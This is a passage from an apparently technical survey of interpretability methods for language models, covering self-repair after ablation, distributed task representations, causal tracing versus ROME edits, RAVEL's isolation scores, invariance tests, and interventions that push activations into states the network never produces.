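It is hard to know which components to remove together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any score based on its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. So they first remove a part that is already known, and then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. Ranking heads by this growth placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared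 with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead began by removing other trios of heads that did similar damage, so the result wasn't just due to damage in general. To use this method, the researcher must already have found the primary heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when later layers can change in response. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though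 one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect.

Their toy model shows how a component can do all the work and still have no total effect. Let u be the input, and let x be a component that normally equals u. The output is

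$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a normal run, f contributes nothing and y = u comes entirely from x. If an experimenter sets x to 0, f supplies u instead and y doesn't change. x would therefore fail a necessity test, even though it normally produces y alone.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, because it rewards a network for coping without those parts. Dropout may still encourage self-repair, but it isn't required. Self-repair also occurs beyond a few selected prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text, and found incomplete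 repair for many heads in later layers, as well as in models of other sizes and families.

However, a small effect from ablation doesn't always mean the network has a second copy. GPT-2 small also has heads that lower the correct name's score. When the name movers are ablated, these heads attend less to that name and lower its score less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two such heads, while the backups work by a different mechanism. McGrath and colleagues found something similar in their model, where late multi-layer perceptrons often lower the score of the most likely word. Compensation was most predictable when they removed attention layer 23 of 32 (a linear fit explained 92% of its variance), yet almost all of it came from those perceptrons lowering the score less, and very little came from other attention layers. A researcher who finds that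 an ablation has little effect should therefore check what changed downstream before reporting a redundant copy.

The repair is usually incomplete, so a necessity test can often still detect the part that was removed. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of a large contribution is easy to see in the logit difference. It is much easier to miss with IIA, which measures only whether the final answer changes. If the logit for 42 is far higher than the logit for 32, losing 30% of the carry's contribution may not change any answers. These experiments removed whole heads or layers, so they don't show whether a network repairs the loss of a small subspace, such as one found by DAS, to the same extent.

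### A variable spread over several positions

A sufficiency test on one site can also fail because the network stores the variable in many places. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt might contain five demonstrations such as "cat" → "CAT", followed by a new word to capitalize. The variable is the task, and they used eight tasks with a 28-layer, 3-billion-parameter version of Llama.

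From layer 4 onward, a probe could identify the task from the last demonstration token with 100% accuracy. But replacing the activation at that token with its average from prompts for another task never made the model switch to that task, at any layer. The first token of the query gave the same result. Replacing the activations at all the demonstration tokens together, at layer 8, made the model capitalize a word in 96% of trials when the prompt demonstrated repeating it. Replacing only the activations at the demonstrated output tokens caused this switch in 94% of trials, while replacing only those at the input tokens never did.

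The 96% comes from 50 trials with a single pair of tasks. The reported average over all 56 pairs is 16.7% (the paper's full table of pairs averages closer to 12%), and only seven pairs reach 50%. So the experiment shows that a joint swap can succeed where single swaps fail, but it doesn't establish where the model stores tasks in general.

Information can also be distributed in more than one way. Each position might hold an indispensable part of the variable, or each might hold a complete copy. Cheng and Zhang favor the first interpretation because replacing ten randomly chosen output positions out of about 19 produced a switch only 10% of the time, while replacing all of them did so 90% of the time. But copies could also produce this result, because the nine positions that still specify the old task may outweigh the ten that specify the new one.

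Other results in the paper seem to fit copies better. Adding strong noise to the last demonstration token didn't reduce accuracy, which would be odd if that token held something indispensable. They ran the noise test on only this one demonstration position, so their conclusion that *no* single demonstration position is necessary is broader than the experiment supports. With one demonstration in the prompt, the model was right 64% of the time, compared with 98% for five, so one demonstration is often enough when nothing contradicts it. When they shuffled the positions in the successful task pair, the model still switched in 55% of trials, although the text reports 0% for this control. A more direct test would be to blank out all the demonstrations but one inside the network and see whether the model still does the task.

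They also describe the query position as necessary but not sufficient, since noise there reduced accuracy by between 53% and 100% in the first half of the network. The first query token belongs to the word that the model has to capitalize or repeat, so the noise may have caused failures by corrupting that word, even if the model's representation of the task was intact. A necessity test needs to show that the *variable* was lost, which is easier when the causal model predicts a particular wrong answer, such as 32 for 17+25.

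### Editing as a further test

Many papers present a successful edit as confirmation that they have found where a network stores something, because a researcher who knows the location should be able to change what is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better at the locations that localization methods identify.

Their main method of localization was causal tracing, a sufficiency test that Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. In one example, the model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

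$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one multi-layer perceptron so that the model gives a new, false answer. Meng and colleagues had chosen which layer to edit partly from average tracing results. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts for which GPT-J gave the correct answer, edited each one at nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

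If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. But the high scores still count against the idea that editing confirms a site, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success at the proposed site is little evidence for that site in particular.

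Hase and colleagues then tried to bring tracing and editing closer together. They devised four other editing problems: making the model output what it had said for the noised prompt, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, and forcing the correct answer from a noised prompt. The last closely resembles causal tracing. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest in the problem that resembled tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

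Their explanation is that tracing identifies where the network carries a piece of information, which need not be where an edit best changes what the network expresses. An edit at one layer may override information that the network accumulated at others. They suggest that many layers *could* store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

This reply seems right to me. In the carry example, someone could edit a late layer so that the network adds ten to every answer. It would then answer 52 for 17+25, but nobody would conclude that this layer had held the carry. The reply answers the charge that causal tracing found the wrong place. But if the questions really are different, a successful edit doesn't support a localization claim either. Hase and colleagues draw this conclusion about the papers that use editing as validation.

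An interchange intervention is stronger evidence of localization than a ROME edit, although both change what the network does. Whole-state patching involves no training, and the output has to follow the causal model on many input pairs, whereas ROME adjusts the weights until the network gives the desired answer. DAS falls somewhere between the two.

### Does a localized variable have to be necessary?

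Researchers disagree about whether a variable is localized at a site that passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. On a strict view it isn't, because the network doesn't depend on the site. McGrath and colleagues mention that earlier work had proposed ablation as a gold standard for evidence in interpretability, and that loss of performance seems a reasonable definition of a component's importance. Their own results are a good reason to doubt the strict view, which would deny that x does anything in their toy model, even though x normally produces the whole output.

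On the more permissive view, a network may hold several sufficient copies of a variable, and each is a genuine location. Wang and colleagues consider a model with two identical circuits joined by an OR. Either circuit reproduces the model's behavior, but they want an explanation to include both because the model uses both. Their completeness test removes the same parts from the proposed circuit and the full model, then checks that the two still perform alike. If the proposed circuit contains only one copy, removing that copy leaves it empty, while the full model still works using the other copy.

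Their own circuit of 26 heads did well on this test when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found removals after which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even a detailed account of a small model may leave out parts that can perform the task.

Wang and colleagues use a reasonable compromise to decide what belongs in a circuit. A component belongs if removing it does damage once some other set of components has been removed, even if removing it alone does none. By this standard, A belongs in the OR network, because the carry is lost if B is removed and then A. The standard is weaker than plain necessity, but it still excludes components that never matter, whatever else is removed.

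The test doesn't settle how to treat dormant backups, which would also pass. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact network or the ones that compensate after its removal, and they leave the question open. Experiments can determine whether a head is active on ordinary prompts, but whether the network "has" the variable in a head that only becomes active after damage depends on what "localized" means. If the claim is about how the network normally adds, it seems fair to leave such a head out of the account and mention it separately. A second copy that is already active in the intact network should be included.

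The evidence needed also depends on the purpose of the claim. Monitoring a variable requires finding only one reliable copy, but deleting dangerous knowledge from a model requires finding every copy, including the dormant ones, because a backup that takes over after the deletion would undo it.

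## Testing whether only the intended variable changes

A site can pass a sufficiency test because it holds every variable, including the intended one. Suppose a language model reads "Paris is in the country of", and a researcher replaces the whole activation vector at "Paris" with the vector that the model computes for "Tokyo". If the model answers "Japan", the site is sufficient for the city's country. But the same swap would probably also make the model say that Paris is in Asia and that its people speak Japanese, because every later layer receives Tokyo's vector instead of Paris's. The swap changes more than the country, so it lacks specificity in the sense used for interventions.

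In the addition examples, a side effect could appear in the answer itself, as when 17+25 came out as 37. But a question about a city's country has a one-word answer, which doesn't show whether the swap also changed the city's language or continent. The researcher has to repeat the swap with questions about those.

### Changing one fact about a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this idea into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities it has six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The proposed site is a subspace of the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. To test a subspace for the country, with Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, the experimenter makes the same swap under several prompts:

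- "Paris is in the country of" should now give "Japan".
- "Paris is in the continent of" should still give "Europe".
- "People in Paris speak" should still give "French".

The source prompt can be a Wikipedia sentence that mentions Tokyo without asking for any attribute. Because such a source contains no finished answer, using it rules out the rival explanation that the swap merely copies one.

The benchmark scores the two requirements separately and then averages them. Let F be the subspace and A the attribute it should hold. The prompt x asks for A about the base entity E, x* asks for some other attribute A* of E, and x′ is the source prompt about the entity E′. Write II(x, x′) for the model's output on x after the swap. Then

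$$\mathrm{Cause} = \Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(x,x') = A_{E'}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\big[\mathrm{II}(x^*,x') = A^*_{E}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso})$$

where k is the number of attributes and each probability is a share of the test examples.

The evaluation generally uses only prompts that the model answers correctly without any intervention. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores 100% on Iso and 0% on Cause (or slightly more, if the two cities sometimes share the attribute), for an average of about 50%. This is the baseline for the results below, which are percentages for the 32-layer model Llama2-7B, averaged over all five kinds of entity.

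| Intervention | Entities not used in training | Wordings not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (calculated from the formula) | 50 | 50 |
| Whole-state patching | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Whole-state patching scores worse than no intervention, because it loses more on Iso than it gains on Cause. This is puzzling because the paper reports each method's best layer. A swap at the city's name in the last layer comes too late to affect the answer, so it should score about 50%. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation vector as a longer list of features that are mostly zero, also score below 50%. Some of that shortfall may come from errors in reconstructing the vector.

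Plain DAS is only about seven points better than doing nothing. It is trained only to raise the Cause score, with no penalty if the subspace also picks up other attributes. In one example from the paper, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which also trains the subspace to leave the answers about other attributes unchanged. This raised the score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 points on new wordings.

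Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause scores and lowered Iso scores, as one would expect if the extra dimensions hold other attributes. Multi-task DAS did well with only about 4% of the dimensions.

The choice of layer also depends on whether the researcher measures specificity. For the country subspace that multi-task DAS found, Cause was fairly high at layer 8, but Iso was only 0.5, so half of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. By layer 16, Iso had risen to 0.8. Someone looking for the earliest layer where the country could be changed would have chosen layer 8, where the attributes were still mixed together.

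### Pairs on which nothing should change

In the isolation test, the experimenter changes the country and asks about something else. A complementary test uses a source in which the variable has the *same* value as in the base, so swapping only that variable should not change any answer. If the variable is the carry and the base is 17+25, the source could be 38+46. Both sums produce a carry, so the network should still answer 42. If the site also held the two ones digits, the network would compute 18+26 and answer 44.

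For each variable, *PLOT* separates test pairs whose source changes the variable (the sensitivity set) from pairs whose source leaves it unchanged (the invariance set). Earlier work, including the paper that introduced DAS, mixed the two kinds. According to *PLOT*, this mixing lets a method that has found nothing get a high score if enough of the pairs call for no change.

The arithmetic is simple. Let q be the share of test pairs on which the output should stay the same, S the accuracy on the sensitivity set and V the accuracy on the invariance set. The overall score is

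$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1-q)\,S + q\,V$$

An intervention that does nothing has S = 0 and V = 1, so it scores q. If 80% of the pairs should leave the output unchanged, it scores 80%. The next table compares this intervention with three other hypothetical ones.

| Intervention | S | V | Score if q = 80% | Score if q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Often fails to change the variable | 40% | 100% | 88% | 70% |
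| Changes the variable and much else | 100% | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| Mostly correct on both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With q at 80%, an intervention that fails on most of the pairs that matter scores 88%, almost as much as the good one. On a balanced set, the good intervention leads by 20 points, and doing nothing scores no better than 50%. But two interventions that fail in opposite ways still both score 70%. One has too little influence on the variable, and the other changes other information along with it. To improve the site, a researcher would need a larger subspace or a stronger intervention in the first case and a smaller subspace in the second, and only separate figures for S and V show which case applies. The Disentangle score has the same weakness because it is also an equal average of two accuracies.

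*PLOT* reports sensitivity and invariance separately for the network that compares two pairs of objects. Both were at least 0.99 for each of the two equality variables, with *PLOT*'s own method and with DAS, so neither kind of failure was common. For a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, the paper reports only the equal-weight average of the two measures, taken over the three internal carries. Its best method without DAS scored 0.936, and a reader can't tell which kind of pair kept the score below 1. For multiple-choice questions, the paper tests only pairs that change the variable, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well, but one that copies too much is easier to miss.

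An invariance set should also use sources that match the base on the named variable and differ from it on as many others as possible. If the source for 17+25 were 27+15, both the carry and the total would be the same, so even a swap of the finished answer would pass.

### Excluding rivals one contrast at a time

A swap can leave most other variables alone and still change the wrong variable, if that variable usually changes together with the intended one. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, dealt with several such variables in a study of negation. They gave two language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, a list of assumptions and a claim, and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. For example, the claim "John visited PlaceA" must be false given "John did not visit PlaceA", but can't be determined given only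 that John didn't visit PlaceB.

The causal model has four variables for each assumption: its polarity (affirmative or negative), the claim's polarity, whether the two polarities agree, and whether the assumption and the claim describe the same event. If an assumption describes the same event as the claim, the answer is "true" when their polarities agree and "false" when they don't. If no assumption does, the answer is "unknown".

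Suppose a subspace seems to hold the claim's polarity. In the base, both sentences are affirmative and describe the same event, so the answer is "true". The table shows what the model should answer after a swap, depending on what the subspace really holds.

| Source | Claim's polarity | Assumption's polarity | Agreement | Source's answer | Nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim is negative | false | true | false | false | true |
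| Both are negative | false | false | true | true | true |
| Only the assumption is negative | true | false | false | false | true |

No single row is enough to show that a subspace holds the claim's polarity. When only the claim is negative, a subspace that holds the agreement or the source's answer would give the same output. The row where both sentences are negative rules out those two alternatives, but not a subspace that holds the assumption's polarity. The row where only the assumption is negative rules out all three, but a subspace with no influence on the output would pass. Only a subspace that holds the claim's polarity gives the right output in every row.

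For this reason, Doan and colleagues report the lowest accuracy across the contrasts instead of the average. An average of 80% could come from two perfect contrasts and one at 40%. The rival that the weak contrast was meant to rule out would then remain plausible. At the last token of the claim, the lowest accuracy for the claim's polarity was 88.1% in Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in Phi-4 Mini. For the assumption's polarity, the figures were 70.2% and 68.3%.

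At the token just before the answer, the lowest accuracy for the claim's polarity in Qwen3-8B fell to 13.3%. Disrupting the subspace found there still reduced accuracy by 37.5 percentage points more than disrupting a random subspace of the same size. The model clearly depended on that subspace, but the contrasts show that the subspace didn't hold the claim's polarity in a form that a swap could transfer, which a necessity test alone would have missed.

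The test for event matching includes a contrast in which the correct output after the swap differs from the ordinary answers to both the base and the source. The base has two polarities that agree but no matching event, so its answer is "unknown". The source has a matching event and opposite polarities, so its answer is "false". If the swap transfers only the fact that the events match, the model should answer "true", because the base's polarities still agree. Across all the contrasts for event matching, the lowest accuracy at the end of the claim was 90.7% for Qwen3-8B and 88.4% for Phi-4 Mini.

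The subspace for agreement scored even higher, over 99% in both models and at both token positions. But the table's columns for "agreement" and "source's answer" are identical, so these contrasts can't separate the two. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that, as long as the events match, their agreement variable is indistinguishable from an abstract decision between true and false.

They found a further problem when they took the source from a prompt with no matching event. If the source's polarities had the opposite relation to the base's, the swap reversed the answer at least 99.6% of the time, as predicted. If the relation was the same, the answer should have stayed the same, but it did so in only 0.1% to 13.5% of cases. The swap was reversing the answer almost regardless of what the source contained. In the worst case the two accuracies were 99.9% and 0.1%, which average to 50%, the same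 score as an intervention that does nothing. Testing only the pairs where the answer should change would have produced a nearly perfect result.

### Correlated variables

Contrasts like these require examples in which the rival variables do not change together, and ordinary text may contain few of them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with generated sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. Linear probes for the concepts worked consistently up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse. If two concepts always occur together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions, but in theory a couple of exceptions are enough.

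The same experiments show why specificity has to be tested by intervention. Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features were informative about only one of the four concepts, although a probe generally needed about ten features to reach its best performance on a concept. Yet changing the top feature for one concept often affected several concepts. The features' effects hardly interacted, so interference between features doesn't explain this result. A feature can respond only to tense when the network processes a sentence and still affect sentiment when an experimenter raises its activation. Specificity in the neuroscientists' sense, which concerns what a response varies with, therefore doesn't guarantee the kind required for a localization claim.

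Experimenters can sometimes construct cases that separate two variables that normally occur together. Within a single scene, for example, the object a robot has to pick up determines where it has to reach. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates the two by copying activations from a source episode with the instruction "Pick up the banana" into a base episode with the instruction "Pick up the apple". The objects' positions are swapped between episodes, so the banana in the source is where the apple is in the base. The arm should turn to the banana if the copied activations encode the object, and keep moving toward the apple if they encode the place. In the early to middle layers, activations at the noun determined which object the robot chose, while activations at other text tokens in later layers carried spatial information.

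### Is a side effect on a linked variable a failure?

Some variables are related in the world. A city's country determines its continent, with a few exceptions such as Russia, and usually predicts its language. Huang and colleagues had difficulty separating country from language. Intervening on a subspace that DAS found for either one also changed the other. Multi-task training didn't solve the problem, and all five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs of attributes, but language and continent could be separated.

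On one reading, localization has failed. The benchmark treats the six attributes as separate variables, any of which can change while the others stay fixed. If an intervention that changes Paris's country to Japan also changes its language to Japanese, the subspace encodes more than the country. The researcher should then make a weaker claim, perhaps that the subspace encodes country and language together.

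On the other reading, the side effect is a correct consequence of the change. If the network computes the language from the country, then changing Paris's country to Japan should make it answer "Japanese", just as removing the carry from 17+25 should change the leading digit of the answer. A causal model with an arrow from country to language predicts this output, but the Iso score counts it as an error. Huang and colleagues describe such changes as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects" and mention two knowledge-editing benchmarks that do account for which attributes entail which.

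Which reading is right depends partly on whether the network derives the language from the country. If it does, changing the country should change the language, but changing only the language should leave the country unchanged. The observed side effects ran in both directions, which seems to favor the first reading. But this evidence is weak, because a subspace trained to change the language could do so by changing the country. The network might also compute the language at a later token, whereas the benchmark covers only the last token of the city's name.

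An invariance pair would be more informative. Geneva and Zurich are both in Switzerland, but people mostly speak French in Geneva and German in Zurich. If a researcher replaces Geneva's value in the supposed country subspace with Zurich's, the model should still answer "French", because the country hasn't changed. If it answers "German", the subspace holds the language, or something else about Zurich, in addition to the country. Moscow and Vladivostok, which are in the same country but on different continents, could be used to test whether the subspace also holds the continent. The test needs only a few such pairs, provided the model answers both unaltered prompts correctly.

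The methods also failed to separate latitude from longitude, and here the second reading is much less plausible. Changing a city's latitude implies nothing about its longitude, so a side effect can't be a logical consequence. The network may store the two coordinates together, or the methods may have missed the subspaces that separate them.

Even people who knew how the network worked could disagree about whether changing a city's country should also change its language, because they want different things from the claim. Someone who edits a fact may want its consequences to follow, so that a model that places Paris in Japan also says that people there speak Japanese. Someone who wants to change only the country would consider the change in language a defect. Either standard is defensible if the researcher decides before the experiment which variables depend on which. Deciding afterwards is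 riskier, because almost any unwanted change can then be called a consequence.

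## Keeping interventions within states the network produces

A swap can give the predicted answer and leave every other variable unchanged, but still be misleading about how the network works without intervention. If the intervention puts the activations into a state that no prompt produces, the later layers have to process inputs that never occurred in training.

### What to put in place of an activation

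How far an intervention takes the network from its normal states depends first on the replacement value. For example, a site might hold only two numbers, always (3, 1) when a sum has a carry and (3, −1) when it doesn't. The base input has a carry, and a researcher wants to remove it.

| Replacement | New state | Distance to the nearest normal state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 3.2 |
| Average over many prompts | (3, 0) | 1.0 |
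| Original plus random noise, for example (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 1.4 |
| Whole activation from a source without a carry | (3, −1) | 0 |

Zero does worst here because the first number is always 3, whatever the sum. Let h be the activation on a random prompt, μ its average and c any fixed replacement. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-c\rVert^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert c-\mu\rVert^2$$

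so the average is closer to the normal activations than any other fixed value, and zero is worse by the squared length of the average. But the average can still be a state that never occurs, such as (3, 0), which lies halfway between "carry" and "no carry".

Adding independent noise to each coordinate of an activation vector moves the vector farther as the number of dimensions grows. With a standard deviation of σ on each of 768 coordinates, the noise moves the vector by about 28σ, mostly in directions along which normal activations may hardly vary.

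Replacing a whole activation with one copied from a source input usually moves the vector further than replacing it with the average activation. The expected squared distance between the activations on two random prompts is twice that between one prompt's activation and the average. But the site does produce the copied activation on some prompt, so distance from the base activation is a poor measure of how abnormal the new state is.

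Copying an activation from a run on another input guarantees only that the patched site holds a value the network produces. Suppose a researcher copies the last token's activation from a run on 30+47 into a run on 17+25. That activation is normal for the last token, but the earlier tokens still hold 17 and 25, and later layers can read both the copied activation and the earlier tokens.

### Half of one state and half of another

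Copying only part of an activation also loses the guarantee that the state at the site is one the network produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose all the normal states for some class of inputs lie in a disc of radius r centered at the origin, with the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the center. Some combination of this kind falls outside every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, because only in such a box can each coordinate take any of its values whatever the others are.

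Variables in a computation usually depend on one another. A site might store both the sum of the ones digits and the carry, which for 17+25 are 12 and 1. Swapping in only the carry from 30+47 leaves a sum of 12 with a carry of 0, which correct addition never produces. The researcher wants this combination, because the causal model's prediction of 32 comes from changing only the carry. So an impossible combination doesn't by itself discredit an experiment.

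### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a very small network to show how an impossible combination can mislead. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again:

$$h = x\,w_1,\quad w_1=(1,0,1), \qquad y = w_2\cdot h,\quad w_2=(0,2,1)$$

For x = 3, the hidden state is (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2·0 + 3 = 3. The first hidden value is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but changing it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output, because the network doubles it and adds it in, but it is 0 for every input. Only the third value both varies with x and affects the output.

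Swapping along a direction v of length 1 changes how far the hidden state extends along v and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. For a source input one unit larger than the base input, the output changes by

$$\text{effect}(v) = (v\cdot w_1)(v\cdot w_2)$$

The first factor is how much v varies with the input, and the second is how strongly the output depends on v.

| Direction swapped | Variation with input | Influence on output | Effect |
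|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Whole state | | | 1 |

Swapping either of the first two neurons alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along the direction halfway between them has the same effect as swapping the whole state. With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (3, 0, 3) into (4, 1, 3). The output is then 2·1 + 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The disconnected neuron's activity differs between the two inputs, and the swap converts part of this difference into activity of the dormant neuron. Makelov and colleagues prove that such a mixture works best when its two parts are equal.

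This direction would pass most of the tests in the previous sections. A probe can read x from it perfectly. It is sufficient, because swapping the state's component along it transfers x, and it even looks necessary, because setting that component to zero makes the output 0. But swapping the first two neurons together has no effect, since that also copies the dormant neuron's 0. As the last rows of the table show, the plane of these two neurons contains two directions at right angles with effects of 1 and −1, which cancel unless an experimenter changes one without the other.

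### The order of two names

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. The variable is whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information into the residual stream, where the name movers in later layers read it. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) of layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

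This MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations and then compresses them back to 768. The compression therefore has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden activations within this null space doesn't affect the layer's output, so the layer has plenty of room for the disconnected component of the mixture.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in these hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". A 100% reduction closes the gap on average, and a larger one gives the wrong name the higher average score. The second figure in each cell is the share of prompts on which the swap changed the model's answer to the wrong name.

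| What they swapped | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8%; 0.0% | 123.6%; 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7%; 4.2% | 140.7%; 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%; 0.2% | 127.5%; 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0%; 0.0% | 13.9%; 0.4% |

Swapping the MLP's state along one learned direction removed nearly half of the gap, while swapping the whole state slightly widened it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, even though that part can't influence anything by itself. The direction was close to an equal mixture, with lengths of about 0.65 for the disconnected part and 0.75 for the rest. On ordinary prompts, the MLP wrote little about the order of the names in the direction that the name movers read, but after the swap along the learned direction, it wrote a strong signal there.

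In the residual stream the first three rows are much more alike. The null space has a different definition here, because no direction is invisible to all the later layers. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if the three main name movers ignore it when deciding where to attend, so their check misses routes through other heads. They also computed the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, and its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors. (The learned direction also has a larger effect than the whole state, an excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace largely to the training objective.)

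The test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular sentences can't explain the MLP result. Using only one dimension doesn't explain it either. With 100 dimensions, the swap removed 62% of the gap and changed 13% of the answers, and Makelov and colleagues report that the illusion was slightly stronger.

They also trained DAS on the hidden activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled so that the size of its output matched that of the real layer. They left the real layer in place and added to its output the difference that the swap made to the random MLP's output. This reduced the gap even more than the direction in the real MLP had, though they give no figure. The rest of GPT-2 kept its trained weights, so this is a narrower test than repeating the analysis on a fully random network. But it shows that a direction with this effect doesn't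 depend on what the MLP has learned. It is enough for the MLP to sit between the heads that write the information and the heads that read it.

They therefore expect such directions to be common. Whenever one component passes information to a later one through the residual stream, the MLPs in between also receive it, so it should be readable from their hidden activations. These MLPs can also write in the direction that the later component reads. Both would then be true even of an MLP that normally plays no part in the task.

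### Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum

The second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 such pairs of facts, covering eight relations, and trained a separate direction for each pair at each tested layer. Swapping along the direction in an MLP often changed the answer to that of the other fact. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and swapping the MLP's whole state had a negligible effect.

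This helps to explain why ROME can edit a fact in almost any layer, as Hase and colleagues found. For each swap along one direction in an MLP, Makelov and colleagues constructed a weight change, of the same form as a ROME edit, that has the same effect on the layer's output at that token. They also approximated real ROME edits by interventions on a single direction. In layers 20 to 35, the approximation behaved much like the edit, but when they removed its disconnected part, it produced less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the false answer's probability. So an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the edit, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

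They recommend running methods such as DAS at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and checking what a direction does inside the network as well as its effect on the answer. At a bottleneck, no earlier component at that position can send its signal around the site. In the conference version, they also argue that a direction at a bottleneck therefore can't be both influential and dormant. The toy network is a counterexample, because everything passes through its three hidden neurons and one of them is still dormant. A bottleneck lowers the risk, but the other checks are still necessary.

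### A dispute about the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider these directions discoveries about how networks represent information.

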